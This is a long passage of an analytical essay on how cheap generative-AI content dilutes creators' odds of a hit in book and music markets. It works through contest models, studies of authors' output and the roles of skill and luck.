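|---|---|---|---|
| Old works | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 120 |
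| Added works | 20,000 | none released | 1 in 1,200 |
| All works | 30,000 after the influx | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 |

Old works keep about 83 of the 100 places, so an old work's odds fall by a sixth, while the average odds across all works fall by two thirds. This example illustrates the saturation counterargument, which requires only that w be small.

Evidence on w for books is rough. Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI detector on a sample of Amazon ebooks and found that books with AI text had 5.9 ratings on average, against 81.9 for the others. Taken at face value, this makes w about 0.07, so adding two such books for every old one would lower an old book's odds by 13 percent. But many of the human-written books came out before AI books existed and have had longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for this and comparing books within the same category and month, they found that books with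 AI text had 61 percent fewer ratings, which makes w about 0.39 and the fall in odds 44 percent.

Both figures describe ordinary books, so neither is quite right for hits, which are exceptional. In the bell-curve example, a work from the weaker distribution is 42 percent as likely as an old work to pass level 1, but only 17 percent as likely to pass level 3 and 11 percent as likely to pass level 4. If AI books are like this, w is smaller for bigger hits. The same influx could then seriously crowd the middle of the market but barely affect the top.

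The formula also spreads the loss evenly over all old works, which is unrealistic because a new travel guide competes mostly with other travel guides. Travel releases rose 9.1-fold, so if w were 0.1, an older kind of travel guide would have lost 45 percent of its odds within that category. The formula gives no loss in education and teaching, because the busiest month of 2025 had about a tenth fewer releases than the busiest month of 2022.

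Unequal chances also change the free-entry result. In the earlier market, a hit is worth $1,000,000, a work costs $5,000 and the odds are 1 in 200. Suppose someone with an AI tool can make a work for $500, but with a tenth of the usual chance, or 1 in 2,000. That work is worth $500 on average, the same as its cost, so entering brings no average profit even though the cost has fallen by 90 percent. If the cost falls to $100, people enter until an AI work's odds are 1 in 10,000, and a work made the old way then has odds of 1 in 1,000. Makers who still spend $5,000 lose money on average and have a reason to leave or switch.

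The odds of old works therefore depend on c ÷ w, the cost of making new works with the same total chance of a hit as one old work. Those odds fall only if the tools reduce cost by a larger proportion than they reduce each new work's chance. Goldberg and Lam likewise conclude from a model of creators and searching buyers that AI's cost and quality advantages together determine congestion and crowding out. People who upload for pleasure or to collect royalties on fake plays are an exception, because they may upload works regardless of their chance of a real hit.

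### Growth in demand

A growing audience doesn't add places to a top 100, so it can't restore the odds of a rank hit. It can restore the odds of a threshold hit. If demand grows by a fraction d, an old work's sales change by a factor of

(1 + d) ÷ (1 + a × w)

If the effective pool grows by 20 percent, demand must grow by as much to keep an old work's sales unchanged. If demand doesn't grow, the work's sales fall by a sixth, and a book that would have sold 11,000 copies misses a threshold of 10,000.

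New works can also bring in demand of their own, as when someone who never bought books finds one about an obscure hobby. A common way to write this is

total attention = μ × s^g

where s is the amount of content and μ measures how popular the subject is. If g is 0, new content only divides the existing audience. If g is 1, every addition brings its own audience and takes nothing from anybody. At 0.5, tripling the content raises total attention by 73 percent, so attention per work falls by 42 percent instead of 67.

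Aguiar and Waldfogel's demand estimates suggest a low g for downloaded songs. They estimated how readily buyers substitute one song for another by comparing 17 countries, since larger countries tend to have more songs on sale. Their preferred estimate puts g at no more than about 0.25. Tripling the entire catalogue with equally good songs would then raise total sales by at most 31 percent, and each song would sell at least 56 percent less. Estimates from other methods allow a g of up to nearly 0.5. All of these estimates are for people who paid for each song. Streaming subscribers, who pay nothing extra for another play, may respond differently.

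New works also compete with everything released before them. Aguiar and Waldfogel ran a version of their simulation in which nobody can predict which songs will succeed, so the added songs are as good on average as the others. Tripling the number of songs released in 2011 lowered average revenue per new song by just 10 percent, from about $10,500 to $9,500, because the extra 90,000 songs joined more than two million older ones already on sale. But if releases stay at triple their old level for decades, the back catalogue eventually triples too, and the fall of 56 percent or more then applies.

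### A contest between human and AI creators

So far, existing works have stayed the same as new ones were added. But creators respond to competition, and many of them can take up AI themselves. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) model this in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* with a version of the Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning a prize equals that player's share of everyone's total effort. The contest is like an effective pool in which people choose their own weights.

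Each human creator produces an amount of content x, which counts quality as well as quantity, at a cost that rises faster than x. AI learns from human work, so the amount that one AI user can produce depends on the human total s:

AI user's content = α × s^b

Here α measures how efficiently the AI uses its training material, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how much it gains from having more. If m people use AI, a human creator's share of the attention is

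x ÷ (s + m × α × s^b)

Suppose ten human creators each produce 10 units, so s is 100 and each has 10 percent of the attention. The default values in the simulations by Yao and colleagues give an α of 1 and a b of 0.6, so one AI user produces about 16 units. If ten AI users join the market, each human's share drops to 3.9 percent. If instead five of the ten humans switch to AI, s falls to 50, each AI user produces only about 10.5 units, and each remaining human's share falls only slightly, to 9.8 percent.

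Yao and colleagues analyse one version of the model in which AI is a single extra competitor that human creators cannot use, and another in which every creator can switch to it free of charge. Both versions take the number of human creators as given, so they show more about how existing creators respond to AI than about what happens when many new creators arrive. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) lets creators make a work by hand at a cost, use AI or make nothing, so the number of works can change.

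Yao and colleagues model AI as a single competitor and prove that the market has exactly one stable outcome if AI's output grows at least as fast with human content as the audience does. They also prove that AI can reduce the total amount of human content only by a limited factor, which they find encouraging. But this limit is loose and grows with α, and it applies only to the total, so individual creators could do much worse. In their simulations, human creators produced and earned less as AI improved.

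When everyone can switch to AI, the creators with the highest costs do so first. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them end up using AI and only a few very efficient people still work by hand. In the simulations, the average creator who still works by hand then does better than before, and sometimes better than the AI users. This is partly because the least successful creators are no longer in that group.

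With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators, A and B. When A switches to AI, B faces more competition and produces less. A's AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to working by hand. That gives B a chance to adopt AI, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

Much of this depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI output shrinks as soon as people produce less, which keeps human creators from being driven out completely. Real AI systems keep their training when songwriters retire, so this protection is probably weaker in practice than in the model. The second is that only human content increases total attention, so adding AI works can only dilute the attention each work gets. This rules out readers who come for an AI-written guide to an obscure hobby. Even human content attracts little extra attention in the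 simulations, where g is 0.1 and doubling the amount of human content raises total attention by just 7 percent.

Yao and colleagues also ran simulations with five topics of very different popularity. When AI was weak, human creators concentrated on the popular topics. As it grew stronger, they moved towards the less popular ones, because AI had the most human work to learn from in the crowded topics.

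## Odds per work and odds per creator

Cheap tools also let one person make more attempts, so a creator's odds can rise while the odds of each work fall. Suppose each work in a market used to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rank hit. The pool then triples, and the chance falls to 1 in 3,000. If a creator releases n works that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one becomes a hit is

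1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the odds per work and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n works miss.

| Works released | Creator's odds at 1 in 1,000 per work | Creator's odds at 1 in 3,000 per work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 6.5% |

If a creator goes from making one work to making ten while the total number of works triples, their chance of a hit rises from 0.1 percent to 0.33 percent, even though each work's chance falls by two thirds.

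Not everyone can gain this way. If every creator triples their output and the number of slots stays fixed, each has three works at 1 in 3,000 and is back at 0.1 percent, after making three times as many works. Anyone who kept to one work has dropped to 0.03 percent. With k slots, C creators and works that all have equal chances,

expected hits per creator = (k ÷ C) × (own output ÷ average output)

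The average creator's hits therefore depend on how many creators there are, not on how many works they make. If the pool of works triples, the average creator's odds stay the same when existing creators are working faster, but fall by two thirds when newcomers arrive with one work each. This relationship is less strict for hits defined by a threshold, because extra works can add to the total number of hits.

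### Luck over many attempts

Releasing more works also makes a creator's results steadier. Suppose one writer's books each have a 1 in 10 chance of being a hit, and a weaker writer's books each have a 1 in 20 chance. A larger pool of books then cuts the odds per book to a third for both writers.

| | Stronger writer has more hits | Weaker writer has more hits | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One book each, original odds | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
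| One book each, reduced odds | 3.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |
| 100 books each, reduced odds | 70% | 16% | 14% |

With one book each, the two writers nearly always have the same number of hits, usually zero. With a hundred each, the stronger writer usually has more, even at the reduced odds. The luck share rises from 99.1 to 99.7 percent for single books but is only 78 percent for batches of a hundred. Success can therefore become more random for single works even as it becomes less random for prolific creators.

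As a creator makes more works, luck averages out more slowly in total sales than in the number of hits. In the power-law market described earlier, the top work outsells the bottom six combined. Even after dozens of books, a writer's total sales can still depend on whether one of them takes off.

### When extra attempts add little

All of this assumes that the attempts are at least partly independent. If r is the average correlation between the results of one creator's works, n works average out luck only as well as this many independent ones:

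n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.1, 200 books count as fewer than ten independent ones, and no number of books can count as more than ten. Books by one author can easily fail together, for example when a subgenre goes out of fashion or a shop closes the author's account. Books from one AI model may also resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that generating many more product ideas with AI steadily widened their range until it approached that of people's ideas. This is encouraging for people who make many attempts, although a product idea is much shorter than a novel.

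The extra works also can't lose too much quality. Going from one work to ten raises a creator's odds of a hit only if each of the ten keeps more than a tenth of the chance the single work would have had. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author with and without AI text. In 2023, the AI books drew about 35 percent fewer ratings. At that rate, an author who switched entirely to AI would need about 1.55 times as many books to collect the same number of ratings. The gap had narrowed by 2025. But ratings measure ordinary use, and the loss at the top of the market could be larger.

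An audience might also tire of an author who publishes every week. Reimers and Waldfogel checked whether an author's AI books did better or worse as the author released more of them, and found no clear effect. Readers may not have tired, or their fatigue may have offset the author's growing skill with the tools. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* suggests that a pen name with a following might instead gain from fast releases because its readers don't have to wait, but has no data to test this.

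### Evidence from careers

The calculation above gives all of a creator's works the same odds. Studies of careers support this for works by one person, but not for works by different people. Janosov and colleagues describe the equal-odds rule, under which a person's biggest hit is equally likely to be any of their works. They trace the rule to a 1984 paper by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton.

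Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tested the idea on 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's success by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was as likely to be the first as the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tended to produce their best paper in the first two decades of their careers, but the timing looked the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers. Differences in how many papers physicists published each year were therefore enough to explain the pattern.

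Physicists differed greatly in how well their papers usually did. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which the success of every physicist's papers is drawn from the same distribution and only the number of papers varies. It wrongly predicted how the success of a physicist's best paper changes with the number of papers they publish. A model that multiplies a constant for each person, called Q, by a random draw for each work fitted much better. Janosov and colleagues later applied this model to creative careers.

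A scientist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect their best to reach 30 citations. A scientist with a Q of 10 and the same output can expect their best to reach 250. Doubling output adds seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

Sinatra and colleagues conclude that high output alone does little for the chance of a major paper. However, both scientists' best papers gain about the same proportion, a fifth. The difference between the scientists is starker when a hit is defined by a citation threshold. Only 5 percent of the physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations. Under the model's fitted values, each paper has about a 1 in 64 chance of doing so if the scientist's Q is 10, and about 1 in 150,000 if it is 1.2. Going from ten papers to twenty raises the chance of at least one such paper from 15 percent to 27 percent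 for the scientist with a Q of 10, and from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 7,500 for the scientist with a Q of 1.2.

Janosov and colleagues found the same random timing in film, music and books. Their fitted values also imply that the number of books an author wrote was almost unrelated to the books' typical success (a correlation of about −0.08). But the study included only authors with at least 50 books and musicians with at least 80 songs. Most of them had presumably kept an audience or a publisher over a long career, and somebody who uploads 50 AI books in a month may have neither.

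The size of the random part is uncertain. The random draw accounts for 82 percent of the variation among physicists' papers (in logarithms) under the values that Sinatra and colleagues fitted. The values from Janosov and colleagues imply only 54 percent for physics, although the two studies use nearly the same model. The larger the random part, the more repeated attempts steady a creator's results.

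It is also unclear whether Q measures talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model of random citing can also produce the pattern that led researchers to introduce Q. In the basic version, scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations gain more. Whether the advantage lasts matters more than its source to a creator deciding how many works to release.

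A person's typical success may change over a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models these changes, whereas the Q model holds typical success fixed. If success comes in streaks, ten books written in one month all belong to the same good or bad spell, so their outcomes are less independent than those of ten books written over a decade.

### Output per author since AI

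*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* includes data on 824 author names that had released at least one novel with substantial AI text. The researchers compared each name's monthly output before its first AI book with its monthly output over the following year, excluding the month of that book's release. Output rose for 311 names (38 percent). Among the 385 names that released more AI books, it rose for 287 (75 percent).

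The second figure is partly a result of the method, because the group includes only names that went on to publish more, and any further release by a name with no earlier book in the data counts as a rise. The 38 percent figure is a better guide to how often people who try AI go on to publish faster.

The most active quarter of the 385 names produced 60.5 percent of the group's later AI books. Names in that quarter released 4.6 times as many on average as the other names. Because many authors use several pen names, output is probably more concentrated among authors than these figures show.

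Reimers and Waldfogel followed every author in eight smaller Amazon categories, such as fantasy and world history. In each year from 2015 to 2022, the tenth most prolific author released about 20 books, compared with more than 100 in 2025. Authors who had started before the new language models also sped up. Their output, adjusted for career stage, was stable from 2020 to mid-2023 and rose from 2024. The increase came from books with AI text, since their output of books without it stayed steady.

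Over 40 percent of the books new authors released between 2023 and 2025 contained AI text, against about 10 percent for returning authors. The pool is therefore growing both because existing authors publish more and because new authors are joining. Existing authors who kept their old pace now have a smaller share of all attempts, though they lose less than the drop in share suggests if the added books are weak competitors.

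Many of the added books are very weak. In the same eight categories, 36 authors who first appeared in 2024 or 2025 already had 50 or more books each. One had 456 books with a total of 37 reader ratings. If each book had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of becoming a hit, 456 books would give a 14 percent chance of at least one hit. With so few ratings, this author's real odds were surely far lower.

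### Coral Hart's 200 novels

The best-known case of mass production is that of a romance novelist who goes by Coral Hart. According to the New York Times article *The New Fabio Is Claude* (2026), Hart used to release 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names, while also ghostwriting. With AI, Hart released more than 200 in 2025. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that these books appeared under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 each.

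None of Hart's books was a huge blockbuster. This is weak evidence about each book's odds, because if each had a 1 in 3,000 chance of being a hit, a batch of 200 would contain no hits 93.5 percent of the time. Hart still reports earning six figures from the books, which is possible because small sales add up when each book takes so little time. Spreading the books over 21 names may also have helped, since readers who tired of one name could still buy from another.

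It is also possible to earn money with AI without publishing many books. In the genre-fiction study, the top-earning author name for AI books grossed $1.7 million in a year from eight titles. The top-earning AI book sold 80,431 copies in its first year, more than all of Hart's novels together.

Hart's earnings are self-reported, as Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* makes clear, and buyers weren't told that AI had written the books. Hart also has a reason to make the method look profitable, because Hart runs a coaching business that has taught it to more than 1,600 people, according to The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market*.

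Other people may not be able to repeat Hart's result. Hart had written for the romance publishers Harlequin and Mills & Boon long before using AI, and probably knew better than most newcomers what romance readers buy. Krass also describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. He aims to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows, but some of his books have never sold a copy.

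## Whether more entrants make winning more a matter of luck

Adding entrants lowers each one's odds of winning, but that alone doesn't make the outcome more random, just as a lottery doesn't become more random by selling more tickets. The third premise, that a larger pool makes success more random, therefore needs separate support. One possible reason is that audiences copy one another. Another, which applies even without copying, is that a larger pool has more rivals close to the best entrant, so less luck is needed to decide between them.

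### Crowding at the top

Suppose skill scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and n people enter a contest. The expected gap between the best and the second best is

100 ÷ (n + 1)

The gap between the two most skilled entrants is about 9 points with 10 entrants and 0.1 with 1,000. If luck adds anything from zero to one point to each person's score, the most skilled of the ten still wins about 98 percent of the time. The most skilled of the thousand wins only about 40 percent of the time, because about ten rivals are within a point of that person.

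The economist Robert Frank simulated contests for his book *Success and Luck* (2016). Each contestant received random scores for skill and luck, with skill counting for 98 percent of the result and luck for 2 percent. According to Financial Advisor's *Why Luck Plays a Big Role in Making You Rich*, the most skilled contestant won 22 percent of the time with 1,000 contestants and 6 percent of the time with 100,000. Frank concludes that in a large contest "there's rarely a winner who wasn't also very lucky".

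If both scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the most skilled contestant's chance of winning is roughly √(77/n), where n is the number of contestants. That gives 28 percent for 1,000 contestants and 3 percent for 100,000, so Frank probably distributed the scores somewhat differently. In either case, the chance drops steeply as the number of contestants grows.

The winners are still highly skilled. In the even version with 1,000 contestants, the average winner scores about 99.7 for skill and 86 for luck. Luck accounts for only about 1.5 percent of that winner's lead over the average contestant. The audience loses almost nothing when such a winner beats the most skilled contestant, although that contestant may miss out on a career.

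Crowding matters less when there are many slots. If those 1,000 contestants compete for 100 slots, about 97 of the 100 most skilled get in, because luck can change the result only for people near the cutoff. If the pool grows to 100,000 and there are still only 100 slots, luck determines many more of the places, and only about 29 of the 100 most skilled get in.

In a simulation in the magazine Significance, 100,000 PhD students compete for 450 professorships on a score that is 95 percent merit and 5 percent luck. The successful students average 92 out of 100 for merit, compared with 75 for all students, and 69 for luck, compared with 50. Although they are luckier than average, luck adds about one point to their lead over the average student's score, while merit adds about 16.

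A simulation can only show what its assumptions imply. *A Critical Response*, by jbwhit, objects to a different simulation, the Talent vs Luck model, on the grounds that the conclusion can be "baked into the structure" from the start. In the even version of Frank's contest, the most important assumption is that nobody can score above 100, so a larger pool can only put more people just below that ceiling.

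### Skill plus luck without a ceiling

If skill follows a bell curve, it has no upper limit, so a larger pool will usually contain someone better than anybody in a smaller one. The best entrant also keeps more of their lead as the pool grows. When the number of entrants rises from 10 to 1,000, the expected gap between the two most skilled people shrinks by almost half, from 0.54 standard deviations to 0.29. If skill were instead spread evenly over a fixed range, the gap would shrink to about a ninetieth of its original size.

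Suppose success is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and normally distributed. Skill has a standard deviation of 1 and luck has one of 0.5, so their variances are 1 and 0.25, and luck's share of the variance in success is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent. The table shows what happens as the number of entrants grows.

| Entrants | Most skilled entrant wins | Winner's average lead over the mean | Part due to skill | Part due to luck |
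|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | about 36% | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | about 24% | 4.90 | 3.92 | 0.98 |

The most skilled entrant wins less and less often, as in Frank's simulation, and winners need more luck. But winners also need more skill, and the two rise in proportion. Whatever the number of entrants,

skill's expected share of the winner's lead = var(skill) ÷ (var(skill) + var(luck))

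which is 80 percent here. Consider everyone who finishes 3 points above the average. Some of them are very skilled and others mostly lucky, but on average 2.4 of the 3 points come from skill. That average doesn't depend on how many other people entered. A larger pool just means that the winner has a higher total, which divides in the same way.

In this model, winning a larger contest is more a matter of luck in the sense that the best person is less likely to win. But luck still accounts for 20 percent of the variation in success, and a forecaster who knew everyone's skill could explain the other 80 percent at any size of pool. Adding entrants of the same kind therefore doesn't make success more random in the sense that the third premise requires.

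The logarithms of sales roughly follow a bell curve, though sales themselves don't. In the model that Janosov and colleagues fitted to creative careers, the logarithms of the maker's constant and the random draw are added together. The constant share then applies to the logarithm of sales, assuming that luck helps a book in proportion to its appeal.

### Heavier tails

The result changes if luck has a heavier tail than skill, meaning that extreme luck is much more common than a bell curve allows. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) analyses a simple case in which half of all firms have a skill of 1, half have a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. It compares luck that follows a bell curve with "long-tailed" luck, where a value above a very high level is probably above a slightly higher level too. The share of highly skilled firms among those above a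 given level of performance is as follows.

| Performance above | Bell-curve luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 53% |

When luck follows a bell curve, extreme success is nearly proof of skill. But when luck is long-tailed, the share of skilled firms among the most successful eventually drifts back to 50 percent, the same as among all firms, so extreme success is no longer evidence of skill. A larger pool of entrants raises the level of success needed to win, so with long-tailed luck it makes winning more a matter of luck.

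Denrell and colleagues also examine what happens when the market repeatedly removes the weakest performers. If luck is long-tailed and each firm keeps the luck it first draws, the proportion of skilled firms among the survivors rises at first and later declines. If firms draw new luck every period, the proportion keeps rising. A novelist's survival to a fifth book is therefore better evidence of skill when each book depends on new luck than when the novelist still benefits from the luck of the first.

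The effect reverses when skill has a heavier tail than luck. If a few people are vastly more talented than everyone else, a larger pool is more likely to include one of them, and ordinary luck can't outweigh that advantage. More entrants then make the winner easier to predict, at least for someone who can recognise talent.

Sales figures alone can't show which of these is right. Among bestselling authors, the top 1 percent stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author, according to Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*. Huge differences in either skill or luck could produce that gap.

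Under some conditions, the top performers may be worse than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model, published by Denrell and Liu in 2012, in which performance depends on merit and on how strongly early results reinforce themselves. Performers differ more in this reinforcement than in merit, so those at the very top tend to be the ones whose early luck was reinforced most. The second best have the highest expected merit.

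In an analysis of 8,297 acts on the Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008, acts that reached the top 20 were predicted to peak between 40 and 45 with their next single. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. Liu and Tsay suggest that record labels should sign the second group, and they cite PSY, whose success with "Gangnam Style" nobody could repeat. Some decline is normal after any extreme result, but that alone wouldn't make the top group do worse than the group below it. Still, the result for a range as narrow as 22 to 30 may be partly due to chance. Labels also want the hit an act already has, as well as its next one.

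Large contests also favour risk. In a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, as the number of rivals grows, the average quality of a competitor's performance matters less and its variability matters more. Suppose one writer's books score an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a more erratic writer's books average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Half of the steady writer's books score above 1, compared with 31 percent of the erratic writer's. Both have a 16 percent chance of scoring above 2, but the erratic writer's books are 17 times as likely to score above 4. The steady writer usually does better in a small market, but in a huge one the top place usually goes to the erratic writer, whose results are harder to predict.

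If readers reward extremes, even a very large number of competent, similar AI novels would win few of the top places. But they would give human authors a reason to take more risks.

### What AI does to the spread of skill

In the examples so far, a larger pool has meant more of the same kinds of people, but generative AI may also change how much entrants differ in skill, which directly affects the luck share. When the standard deviation was 1 for skill and 0.5 for luck, as in the earlier example, the luck share was 20 percent. If the tools help weaker creators so much that the spread of skill halves to 0.5, the luck share rises to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 50 percent, even though the spread of luck is unchanged.

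The "paradox of skill", which the investment strategist Mauboussin popularised, is that when everyone becomes highly skilled, they also become similar, and luck decides more of the results. Liu and Tsay trace the same mechanism to March and a co-author's 1977 study of school superintendents in Wisconsin. Repeated selection had removed the weaker candidates, and the chances of promotion or dismissal hardly differed among those who remained.

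Frank's argument seems to rely on something similar. The review *Frank, Success and Luck* quotes him as writing that huge rewards attract enormous numbers of contestants, and that luck matters more when there are more of them. The reviewer inserts "highly competitive" in brackets before "contestants". The insertion is important because entrants who have no chance of winning do not reduce anyone else's chances.

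Weak entrants can make success easier to predict. In the earlier market of four books, which sold 90, 70, 30 and 10 copies, luck accounted for 10 percent of the variation in sales. If four more books enter the market and everybody knows they will sell nothing, the total variance rises from 1,000 to 1,125, while the average variance among books of equal skill falls from 100 to 50. Luck's share drops to 4.4 percent, although nothing has changed for the original four books.

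The same influx of entrants can therefore lower the share of success due to luck across the whole market while leaving it unchanged among serious contenders. A platform deciding which uploads to ignore needs the market-wide figure, while a publisher choosing between two good manuscripts needs the figure for serious contenders.

The skill-plus-luck model gives everybody the same amount of luck, but luck may matter more for works with greater appeal. Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network like Twitter's and found that success was less predictable when posts varied more in appeal. When every post was equally contagious, perfect knowledge of the starting conditions explained about 93 percent of the variation in success at realistic settings. When contagiousness varied by just 15 percent around its average, it explained only 60 percent. They think this is because more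 contagious posts can spread much further and their reach varies more. Works with unusually low appeal probably don't make success less predictable, since they hardly spread.

#### Levelling

Whether AI narrows or widens the spread of skill is partly an empirical question. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

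Before writing, the participants took a short creativity test, in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. AI ideas made little difference to high scorers' stories. For low scorers, access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 10.7 percent and for how well the story was written by up to 26.6 percent, which brought them level with the high scorers.

This is the levelling that the paradox of skill requires, but the evidence is limited. The participants weren't professional authors, had no financial incentive to write well, and used a model that is now several generations old. Writing an eight-sentence story also doesn't require most of the skills that separate novelists, such as plotting 300 pages or knowing what readers of a genre expect. And the result concerns people who would have written a story anyway. A tool can narrow the differences in quality among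 their stories while also bringing in many other people whose work is much weaker, which widens the spread across the pool.

Books currently seem to show more of the second effect, since AI titles attract fewer ratings than others, though the gap has been narrowing. AI is already competitive in product ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers which products they would buy, ideas from GPT-4 were seven times as likely as students' ideas to rank in the top 10 percent. If AI books improve in the same way, they will have a real chance of becoming hits, and crowding and levelling will matter much more than they do now.

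#### Sameness

Luck may also matter more when works are similar. If two thrillers are nearly interchangeable, a reader's choice between them depends on which one they see first. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas made stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.9 points with one idea available and by 0.7 with five. Each increase is about a tenth of the range between the most and least typical stories that people wrote without AI.

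Later models produce more varied ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues asked a series of models for ideas for new products that college students might buy for under $50, then scored each set of 100 for diversity, with 0 meaning that all the ideas were identical.

| Where the ideas came from | Model released | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, mixed | | 0.763 |
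| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

All but one of the later models did better than the GPT-4 of March 2023. The exception, o3-mini, repeatedly proposed desk organisers, so release date is clearly not the only thing that matters. Mixing models from four companies brought diversity so close to the students' level that the remaining difference could be due to chance. The newest models in the test came out in early 2025, so the findings may understate what current ones can do.

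When researchers asked GPT-4o for a single idea in each of many separate sessions, its diversity score was 0.452, compared with 0.679 when it listed many ideas together. This is less encouraging for a market in which thousands of strangers each ask for one idea, because a model can avoid repeating itself within a list but not across separate sessions. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the lower diversity to the way models pool knowledge. Every session draws on the same pooled knowledge, whereas each person knows a different part of the world.

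But real authors don't all type the same request. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different invented persona in each session, such as a nursing student on night shifts, diversity rose to 0.757. Authors' own tastes and obsessions may have the same effect. People who ask for "a bestselling romance" and upload whatever comes back are probably the most likely to produce near-copies.

### How to measure randomness

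A direct test of the third premise would compare how well people could predict success before and after the pool grew. The study of Twitter by Martin and colleagues shows how to do this. They collected 852 million posts with links from February 2015 and recorded only the information available when each post went out. They trained a statistical model on the first three weeks and used it to predict how often users would share posts from the last week. Testing on new posts is essential because a flexible model can fit almost any data it was trained on.

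Information about the content (the topic, the website and the past success of the same link) explained less than 5 percent of the variation. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained almost 20 percent. Adding the user's past success raised this to 42 percent, or 48 percent for the posts with the most complete information, and further details added almost nothing.

A better measure of a post's appeal might have explained some of the remaining 52 percent of the variation. But past success alone did nearly as well as everything combined, and Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that more data wouldn't help much. In their simulation, when the error in judging a post's appeal grew from 20 to 30 percent of its true contagiousness, the share of the variation that a forecaster could explain fell from 80 percent to below 60.

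Researchers could compare books released in early 2022 with books released in 2025. They would record each author's past sales and each book's category, price and publisher, then train the same kind of model on part of each group and test it on the rest. If more entrants make success more a matter of luck, the model should explain less of the variation in sales for the 2025 books.

But a model could also explain less of the variation in sales merely because more authors are new. Past success was by far the best predictor on Twitter, and newcomers have none. Suppose a model explains 50 percent of the variation among established authors and 5 percent among newcomers, and that average sales and their variation are the same in both groups. If newcomers' share of releases rises from 20 to 60 percent, the overall figure falls from 41 percent to 23, even if the role of luck hasn't changed. New pen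 names would have the same effect, even when the authors using them have published for decades.

Weak entrants can move the figure in the opposite direction, as the four unsellable books did. The solution to both problems is to compare similar entrants, such as established authors with established authors, and to report the whole pool separately. Ibrahim and Zaki did part of this by following the same programmers before and after ChatGPT.

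The result also depends on which measure of success the test predicts. With raw sales, a handful of giant hits can determine the whole result, so it is worth repeating the test with logarithms or ranks. If the test instead predicts whether a work will pass a threshold, accuracy can be misleading because hits are rare. A forecaster who always says "no" is right 99.9 percent of the time when one book in 1,000 becomes a hit, and 99.97 percent of the time when one in 3,000 does, despite being no better at identifying hits.

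Even a perfect version of this test can't separate luck from our ignorance of what makes a work succeed. To separate them, researchers have to release the same works to several audiences that can't see one another's choices and check whether the same works win in each, as Salganik and colleagues did with songs.

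## How audiences that copy one another add luck

Even when audiences don't copy one another, the most skilled entrant is less likely to win a larger contest, but the luck share doesn't necessarily rise. Copying can raise it by letting a little early luck grow, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage. For example, a song gets a few early plays, partly by chance. Those plays make it more visible, because it moves up a chart or people mention it to friends. More people then play it, which makes it more visible still.

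### Two equally good songs

Suppose songs A and B are equally good and each has one play. Each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the plays so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either. If that person picks A, it has two of the three plays, so the next listener has a 2 in 3 chance of picking it. If the second listener also picks A, the chance rises to 3 in 4 for the third. The chance that the first three listeners all pick the same song is 1 in 2. If they ignored the play counts, it would be 1 in 4.

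After 1,000 listeners have copied in this way, every possible split of their plays is equally likely. The leading song averages 75 percent of the plays and has a 1 in 5 chance of getting more than 90 percent. When 1,000 listeners choose independently, the leader averages about 51 percent and almost never reaches 55 percent.

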